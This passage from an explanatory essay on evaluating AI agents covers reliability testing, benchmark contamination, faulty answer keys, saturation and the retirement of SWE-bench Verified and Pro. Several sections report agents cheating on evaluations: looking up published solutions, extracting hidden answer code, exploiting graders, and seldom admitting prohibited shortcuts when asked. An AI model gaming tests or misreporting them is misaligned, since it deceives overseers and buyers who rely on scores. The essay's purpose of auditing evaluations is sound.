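where $t_0$ is the length of the failure-free period so far. Applied to refunds, 500 flawless trials would give an even chance of getting through the next 500, and a one-in-three chance of getting through the next thousand. An observer with good reason to trust the system beforehand could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier evidence. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million hours without failure has to believe in the million hours from the start.

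Fixing each failure as it appears gives diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the old test results don't fully apply to the repaired system.

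In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, testers would have to run 10,000 copies for an average of 114 years to see one failure. They make an exception for slow systems that testers can run at high speed. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure falls to 16 days.

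A refund agent is closer to this exception than to a flight computer. If a simulated conversation takes five minutes, the shop could run 100 at a time and finish 30,000 in about a day. Obtaining 30,000 varied, realistic requests and judging the results correctly would be harder. Butler and Finelli also point out that this work can take longer than running the system. At five minutes per case, staff would need 2,500 hours to check all the results.

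### Can a second agent make up the difference?

The shop might hope to avoid such a long test by having two agents decide every refund and sending disagreements to staff. If each agent fails once in 100 requests and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same request only once in 10,000, so they would rarely agree on a wrong decision.

Engineers tried the same idea decades ago by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates, because observing enough joint failures would again take too long.

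AI agents share mistakes too. *Taxi* (2026) describes a test in which four agents, built on models from three companies, judged whether 2,737 security warnings about computer code were real or false alarms. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 if they had made errors independently at the same rates. Nearly half of the 574 came from one code repository, but without it the agents still shared 309 errors, compared with an expected 65. A shop that uses a second agent would need to measure how often both fail on the same request, because multiplying their separate failure rates could greatly underestimate this.

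### When the answer key is wrong

All these calculations assume that the test identifies failures correctly. A few mistakes in the answer key may have little effect on a comparison of weak agents, but they can invalidate a test that allows no failures.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks that many people considered solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, leading models had levelled off at about 95%, and researchers commonly blamed the remaining errors on faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and checked by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers, removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

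About 5% of GSM8K was faulty, and on most of the fifteen benchmarks, faults caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. But the faults had also hidden real mistakes on easy questions. In one question, a person stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. The question asks what "it" refers to. Most of the models, which were current in January 2025, did not answer that it was the coffee. Hardly any model got a perfect score on most of the benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to fix such mistakes, because they move on to harder benchmarks once scores reach 90% to 95%.

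Removing ambiguous questions makes it clear that failures are due to the model rather than the question. But a perfect score then shows reliability only on clear questions, and some of the shop's customers will write ambiguous ones.

Rabanser and colleagues compared results on their 26 airline tasks with results on the full set of 50, which includes 24 that researchers at Amazon had found faulty. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 tasks. Calibration was also better, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which isn't surprising, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times fails all five runs against a wrong key and still gets a perfect consistency score.

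τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, had a fault of this kind. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and reported $708. The answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations, so the agent failed the task.

Rechecking the failures would correct this, but wrong answer keys can also let an agent pass. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the best agent listed for the full set of airline tasks scored 56%, or 28 tasks out of 50. Only 26 tasks were free of known faults, so it must have passed at least two of the faulty ones. Some of those passes may have been deserved, but an agent can also pass by making the same mistake as the key. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the instructions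 for an automated check of these tasks. The check has AI models look for faults behind failed runs and skip passing runs, so it can't find undeserved passes.

*Veritas* (2026) reports that on 24 of the 146 airline and banking tasks checked in τ²-bench, the correct solution makes no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that handles the task correctly. Refusing invalid requests is part of the job, but a company using the agent would want to know whether it understood the request and explained the refusal.

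The accuracy of the answer key therefore limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. If the key wrongly passes a bad refund in one of every 200 trials, even 30,000 trials with no recorded failures can't show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000.

### The evidence from driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The same formula gives the figure of 30,000 refunds. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

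That is the minimum, and it assumes the cars never cause a death. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars were safe by test driving alone before selling them.

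Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a comparison that covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%.

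This is much stronger evidence about reliability than any benchmark score in this field, because it counts actual harm in real use over a known distance and compares the result with human driving, which the cars would replace. But the mileage is barely enough to draw any conclusions about deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so a small change in the number of deaths would greatly change the comparison.

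The comparison also depends on adjustments to the human injury figures. Waymo increases them because people don't report every crash to the police, and reweights them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results also vary by city and type of crash. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, and by 96% at intersections but only 48% in front-to-rear collisions.

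An independent study supports the general result, except in Austin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but more in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a longer period and leave out crashes in which nobody was hurt.

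Waymo could collect this evidence only by carrying passengers while the risk of death was still uncertain. Kalra and Paddock had expected some uncertainty to remain and recommended regulations designed from the outset to change as the technology developed.

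## What do leaked test items and training for the test do to a score?

The shop can use trials to predict how the agent will handle future refunds only if the agent hasn't seen the trial requests before. Suppose 200 of the vendor's 500 customer-service tasks were in the model's training data, with their answers. The agent gets all 200 right from memory and 250 of the other 300, for a score of 450 out of 500, or 90%. Its success rate on new requests is only 250 out of 300, or 83.3%. If a mistake costs €5, a 90% success rate supports approval, but at 83.3% the agent would only break even.

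A rival agent that has seen none of the tasks and gets 87% of them right would score 435 and come second, although it would do better in the shop. If both agents had memorised the same 200 tasks, the rival would score 461 and lead. In general, if a model has memorised a share $c$ of the items and has a success rate of $s$ on the rest, then

$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)s.$$

Equal exposure therefore raises every score and narrows the gaps between models, but keeps their order. Unequal exposure can change the order too.

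Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items or their answers, before or during the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide it into five types according to which remedies fail against each. Keeping the test private, the best-known remedy, stops only the type in which the items themselves get into the training data. Scores can also rise because of practice, luck or a faulty grader, and what a buyer can still use depends on the cause:

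| Cause | Score level | Ranking | What the shop can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items or answers in training data | Too high | Changes if models saw different amounts | Results on new items |
| Near-copies in training data | Often too high | Changes if models saw different amounts | Results on items with altered facts and rules |
| Answers found during the test | Too high | Favours agents that search for answers | A rerun without access to the answers |
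| Practice on the type of task | Higher, perhaps deservedly | Favours models with more practice | The score, if the job has the same form |
| Choosing the best of many submissions | Too high | Favours vendors who submit more often | A fresh test of the chosen version |
| Graders that accept work not done | Too high | Favours agents that exploit the fault | Results from a repaired grader |

### Test items in the training data

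*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) recounts that GPT-3's developers flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measured contamination in four current base models, which continue whatever text they receive and haven't yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if a model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

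Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, down to a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. With every leaked item marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

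This recalculation can understate a model's ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.66 because only 3.66% of the problems didn't leak, and it solved all of those. The GSM8K figures imply that it got about 92% of the leaked problems right and about 86% of the others. If the others were equally hard and new to the model, the leak added about five points to its score, whereas the recalculation subtracts 74. However, ERNIE may have trained on some of the others without reciting them. The evidence gives a buyer good reason to distrust ERNIE's first place, but doesn't show that it should be ranked last.

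### Near-copies, sources and later events

Developers can search their training data for test items and delete the matches, but this misses blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that repeat a problem in different words. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists these sources among the indirect routes by which test items reach training data. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model's scores to GPT-4's level.

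Better searches for leaked test items look for similar meaning as well as matching text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. It looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same content. A check like this is useful to a buyer, but it covers only the tasks compared, so it can't rule out that the test items were in the underlying model's earlier training data.

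Even private test items can be based on public material. Suppose a benchmark writer bases unpublished refund cases on disputes in a retailer's online forum. A model trained on the forum may have memorized how staff settled each dispute. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private test in clinical genomics built from published case reports.

Answers can also become public after somebody writes the question. An item might ask a model to predict which gene causes a disease from the evidence available in an earlier year. If researchers identified the gene before the model's training ended, the model can recall the discovery instead of predicting it. A search for copied text would find nothing, because the question may be new.

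### Finding out what a model has seen

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs that it included test items. In a memorisation probe, they prompt the model to complete a test item or reproduce a missing part of it. An exact reproduction is strong evidence of exposure if the text is long and distinctive. Because a model can benefit from text it can't recite, failing the probe is only weak evidence that it never saw the item.

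The probes also don't show how much exposure raised the score. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) compared the results of an earlier probe with their own estimates of inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Mistral 7B reproduced the most missing answers (15%) but had the least inflation (8.5 points), while GPT-3.5 reproduced 10% and had 13.1 points of inflation. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support using recitation to measure inflation.

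Some benchmark makers put a long random string of characters in every file as a marker. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that can produce it has probably trained on such a document. But neither method catches a question that somebody copied into a blog post without the string, and filtering works only if developers choose to do it.

Evaluators can also use items written after a model's training data cutoff. This rules out memorised items if the stated cutoff is correct and accounts for all later training, but the new items may still follow familiar patterns. For example, a new refund task may differ from an old one only in the customer's name and the product's price.

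A more direct method is to write a second test that matches the first and compare the scores. The difficulty is making the two tests match, as the repeat of ImageNet showed. Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA and required them to pass four checks:

- Models trained before TruthfulQA came out had to do about equally well on both sets.
- A numerical measure of meaning had to find no significant difference between the sets.
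- A language model trained to tell old questions from new ones had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%.

Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of how inflated current scores are. The check that the two sets of questions were equally difficult was also imprecise. For two of the three older models, the uncertainty in the comparison was more than seven points, so the new questions could have been several points harder and still have passed. Matching the difficulty of a current agent benchmark would be harder, because models from before its release may be too weak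 to complete many of the tasks.

A matching set is most useful to a researcher who wants to know why a score is high. A shop can simply test the agent on its own recent requests.

Published scores rarely come with enough information to judge contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, some from AI developers and some evaluation papers, and none of the documents addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed about how to classify what they read, so the more detailed results are less certain.

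### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access may be able to look up the answers. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched transcripts of past tests at CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some agents had found published solutions to cybersecurity exercises. Others had to fix a software bug and looked at a later version of the program that already contained the fix. CAISI points out that this can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

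Such successes were rare, making up at least 0.3% of runs on the cybersecurity benchmark and at least 0.1% on the coding one. Effects this small would hardly matter to a shop, but those models are old, and a more recent case was much worse. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

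METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if such runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The way the runs were counted changed the estimate more than twentyfold, so it could also determine the model's rank.

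Asking the agent whether it broke the rules isn't enough. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked attempted prohibited shortcuts in cybersecurity tests. When researchers asked about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The institute reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. A shop could ask a vendor whether the agent had internet access during the test and whether anyone read the transcripts.

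### Graders that accept work not done

A grader can also give credit for work the agent hasn't done. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports that it has updated a patient's record but never changes any record. The grader accepts the tool's message as proof, so the score measures how often the agent sent a correct request, not whether the update happened.

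An agent can benefit from the fault in the clinical case without doing anything wrong, but other faults let an agent skip the task entirely. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system built to look for such faults in ten popular agent benchmarks. The system found 219 faults and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

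The researchers then had an AI agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs blocked almost all the original exploits, but the system found new ones when it searched again, and only four benchmarks had become much harder to exploit. After up to three rounds of repairs on those four, the system could exploit fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on two of them it could exploit none. The other benchmarks would need a redesign to fix deeper problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

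These results show what a determined cheat could do, but they don't show how published scores were achieved. In the CAISI transcripts, agents passed by exploiting the grader in at least 0.2% of runs on a coding benchmark and 4.8% on a cybersecurity one. A buyer shouldn't assume that a high score on an exploitable benchmark is fraudulent.

Faulty tasks can also make scores too low. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an AI agent check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026). The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them, including graders that rejected correct work. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, so the true share may be lower. Scores generally rose on the coding benchmarks that the researchers recalculated without the flagged tasks, and some models changed rank.

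### The best of many submissions

Suppose the vendor tests ten versions of its agent on the 500 tasks and publishes only the best result. Even if every version has a true success rate of 90%, the best will score about 92% on average, because it is the one with the most luck. On a 50-task benchmark, it would score about 96%. (These figures assume that the versions succeed and fail independently. The effect is smaller if they make mostly the same mistakes.)

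Publishing only the best of several results can reverse a ranking. If one vendor tests ten versions of an agent, each correct 89% of the time, and publishes the best score, it would beat a vendor with a single agent that is correct 90% of the time in about three cases out of four. The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the published result were the only one.

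Repeated submissions can also reveal the answers. If the vendor changes one reply and the total rises from 450 to 451, the vendor learns that the grader counts the new reply as correct. *BAITBENCH* (2026) includes such repeated querying among the ways test information reaches a model. Repeated querying needn't ruin a ranking, since the ImageNet models kept nearly the same order after years of reuse.

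Trying several versions and keeping the best is fine, and some may really be better. The shop just needs a score for the chosen version on tasks that weren't used to choose it. It could ask how many versions the vendor tested, but a fresh trial would be more informative.

### Practice on the task

Developers also train models on the kind of task a benchmark contains, without using the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained this way were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban the practice, and other athletes took it up.

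They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing power in training, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant $c_e$ marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, and $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement after that. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

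The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 examples from two collections of mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from chance. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for the computing power used to train them.

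Memorised test items probably don't explain the original gap. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, the newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it, but they led by about 12 points when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests.

These models are all old now, and the gaps may be different today. A shop that buys a finished agent still benefits from any practice that helps with refunds. But a vendor choosing a base model to train on 20,000 past refund conversations should compare the candidates after that training, since the current leader may be ahead only because it had more practice beforehand.

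### When exposure does no harm

Some exposure improves the skill that the shop wants. An agent that has trained on thousands of simulated refunds, including a few near-copies of test items, may have learned to apply a returns policy. Angulo and colleagues accept that earlier access isn't contamination in itself. It becomes contamination when the system reaches its score by some means other than the claimed capability. Memorising one retailer's policy is therefore acceptable if the vendor claims only that the agent has learned that policy, but it isn't enough to support a claim that the agent will follow whatever policy it receives.

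Testers can check whether an agent is relying on memory by altering the items. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring, such as new names, different amounts or irrelevant extra details, and reporting the results on both the original and altered items with their uncertainty. The shop's testers could also change a rule, for example by shortening the benchmark's return period from 30 days to 14 and having a customer ask for a refund on day 20. An agent that reads the policy will refuse, while one that remembers the original rule will pay.

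*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test of this kind with 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of these drops could be due to the altered tasks being harder. Testers could check this by giving both versions to people, or to a model that can't have seen the originals. Kimi kept its lead, so the original scores still ranked the two models correctly.

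While solving tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer work, Kimi mentioned apparent requirements of the hidden grader in 9 of 63 tasks, although they weren't in anything it had been given. Its predecessor did so in one. A few of these may be good guesses. In a related test, for example, Kimi listed the vocal ranges that the grader of a four-part harmony exercise would check, but singers' ranges are partly textbook knowledge. However, an earlier study that the researchers cite found that Kimi kept following a hidden rule after testers had changed the task to contradict it. A refund agent with the same fault would keep applying the benchmark's 30-day refund window in a shop that allows 14 days.

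Small drops are harder to interpret. If the refund agent gets 450 of the 500 original tasks right and 435 of 500 altered ones, the drop is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 4. Comparing each task with its altered version would usually narrow the margin. But the shop may not need to know whether the drop is real. If the altered tasks use its own policy and represent its own requests, it can base its decision on the agent's success rate on them, which is 87%, with an interval from about 84% to 90%. At €5 per mistake, the whole interval is above the break-even rate of 83.3%, so the shop can approve the agent even if leaked items inflated the original score.

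## How long does a benchmark remain usable as evidence?

Suppose the shop approves the refund agent because it got 87% of the altered tasks right. A year later that result may be worth much less, for any of these reasons:

- Saturation: every vendor's agent now gets about 98%, so the tasks no longer show which agent is best.
- Contamination: the tasks have leaked, and newer agents have trained on them.
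- A change in the deployed system: the vendor has put a new model behind the agent, so the score describes a system that the shop no longer runs.
- A change in the task or its users: the shop has started selling electronics, which have their own returns policy, or customers have learned which excuses the agent accepts.

Saturation and contamination limit what a benchmark can measure about newer agents, but they don't invalidate the 87% an agent scored before the leak. That result can become misleading if the system or the work it does changes, even if the benchmark's tasks are still secret and difficult. In the earlier example with three types of request, if a tenth of the shop's requests shifted from simple to multi-step, the agent's success rate would fall from 84.2% to 80.4%.

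The shop can check an updated agent by running the same tasks again, even if the test is saturated. If an agent that used to get 490 of 500 tasks right gets 465 after an update, the drop of 5 percentage points is about twice the margin of error, so the update has probably broken something.

### When is a benchmark saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and are also near the highest score anyone can expect. If the scores are close together but still have room to rise, they call the benchmark stagnated. To measure the crowding at the top, they compare the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best $s_5$ on a test of $n$ items:

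$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE},\qquad \text{index}=e^{-R^2}.$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when it is large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92.

The usual standard error formula has $n$ in the denominator, where this one has $\sqrt{n}$. Akhtar and colleagues made the change so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, but it strongly affects the index. With $n$, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which they would class as low. Yet the one-point gap between the first and fifth models is within the usual 95% margin of 1.4 points, so an ordinary test still couldn't separate them. When the researchers tried $n$, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order of saturation,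 but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five.

The study covers 60 text benchmarks, most of which appear repeatedly in large developers' model reports. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, size, languages and answer format. They classed 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were above 0.9. "Nearly half" is a rough count because the categories depend heavily on the formula.

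Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. If MATH-500 had 5,000 problems and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. The advice to use more items is still right, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. But when all the properties were analysed together, age had one of the most consistent links with saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer mainly because they were newer.

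A saturated test can still rule out weak agents, even though it no longer ranks the best ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes this as using the test as a coarse filter. Suppose five vendors score between 97.8% and 98.6% on 500 refund tasks and a sixth scores 88%. The shop can't tell which of the five is best, but it can rule out the sixth. If a mistake costs €20, the shop needs a success rate above 95.2%. The intervals for the top five are entirely above that level, and the interval for the sixth is entirely below it.

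The shop can use the test as a minimum requirement only if the test's tasks resemble the shop's own and haven't leaked, because a weak agent could pass leaked tasks from memory. The required score also has to be below the highest score an agent can achieve on the test, which wrong answer keys can lower.

The top models on a benchmark can have nearly equal scores without having mastered the task. On LiveBench, a general test that its makers update regularly, the top five models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. LiveBench's index was 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, but a buyer who needed 95% would have had to reject all five models.

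### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the project's developers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and everything else still works.

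Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three people on each, and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified on August 13, 2024. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. OpenAI made the new set partly to inform its risk assessments. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that software tasks were a key part of how the company judged whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously.

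The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4%.

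In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the task description left out. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

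The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, not counting any faults in the easier tasks.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the task's ID. OpenAI gave examples but no count of the affected tasks, so outsiders can't calculate how much the leaks raised any model's score.

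OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on February 23, 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks that Scale AI took from 41 software projects. Scale AI left out very small repairs, and the reference solutions changed 107 lines of code on average. It published 731 of the tasks, kept 858 similar ones secret to check later for overfitting, and took the other 276 from startups' private code. The public projects all had licences that require anyone who reuses the code to share the result, which Deng and colleagues expected would discourage companies from training on it.

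The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a check of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of Claude. The check often found tests that barely examined the requested change. One task asked for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. In another, the tests required the software to keep a bug.

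In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied the fix from the project's stored history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 after the test was replaced, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Other testers kept Pro and closed the loophole. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a scientific AI model, reports a score from a version of the official test environment changed so that agents couldn't read the answers in the project history. The change was sensible, but it means the score is no longer strictly comparable with scores from the unmodified version.

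OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, four and a half months after making it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review classed 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. This time the faults included tests that let incomplete repairs pass, as well as overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions.

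OpenAI also reports that the best scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The models may have improved less than this suggests. Deng and colleagues list a top score of 43.6% for models available in autumn 2025, and also describe runs with a $2 spending limit, which could lower scores. Testing conditions can affect coding scores enough that the Center for AI Safety first reproduced OpenAI's published GPT-5.4 result to validate its own set-up (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

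### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

If about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, only about 70% are sound, yet the best model scored 80.3%. As with the τ-bench airline tasks, the model must have passed some of the broken ones. Let $q$ be the share of sound tasks, $a$ the pass rate on them and $b$ the pass rate on broken ones. Then

$$\text{score}=qa+(1-q)b.$$

If $q$ is 70%, a model that passed 95% of the sound tasks would need to pass 46% of the broken ones to score 80.3%. The best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. Only about 512 were sound, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones.

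Weak tests explain some of these passes but probably not all. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as an unstated requirement. A model can pass one of those by remembering the original fix, copying it from the project history, or correctly guessing what the developers wanted. A good engineer sometimes guesses correctly too, so a pass on a broken task can be deserved.

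The score alone isn't enough to determine how the passes were divided between broken and sound tasks. The model could have passed every broken task and only 72% of the sound ones, or about a third of the broken tasks and all the sound ones. These are very different results for someone deciding whether to let the model repair software unsupervised.

### What the withdrawals mean for a buyer

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees a 70% score on SWE-bench Verified in a vendor's presentation and reorganises a team so that the model can sort incoming bug reports. The case is invented, but Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become routine in choosing a model.

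The director can't correct the 70% score, because strict tests made it too low, leaked answers and lenient tests made it too high, and nobody has published enough to calculate the net effect. Sorting bug reports is also a different task from fixing bugs, so even a perfect SWE-bench score would have been weak support for this decision.

Some earlier uses of the scores are still reasonable. A buyer who dropped a model scoring 15% when its rivals scored 70% was probably right, since faults in the tests are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A choice between models a few points apart is worth revisiting, especially if it relied on Pro. Artificial Analysis replaced that one test, and the change was enough to make two leading products swap places.

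A company that has used a coding agent for six months has better evidence than either benchmark provides. It can count how many of the agent's changes its engineers accepted, how many they rewrote, and how many they later reversed. A benchmark's withdrawal is a good reason to check those records, but it doesn't show that the agent is bad. A purchasing rule that requires a minimum score on Verified or Pro needs rewriting, though, because new models can now meet it for the wrong reasons.

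### Does hiding the test make it last longer?

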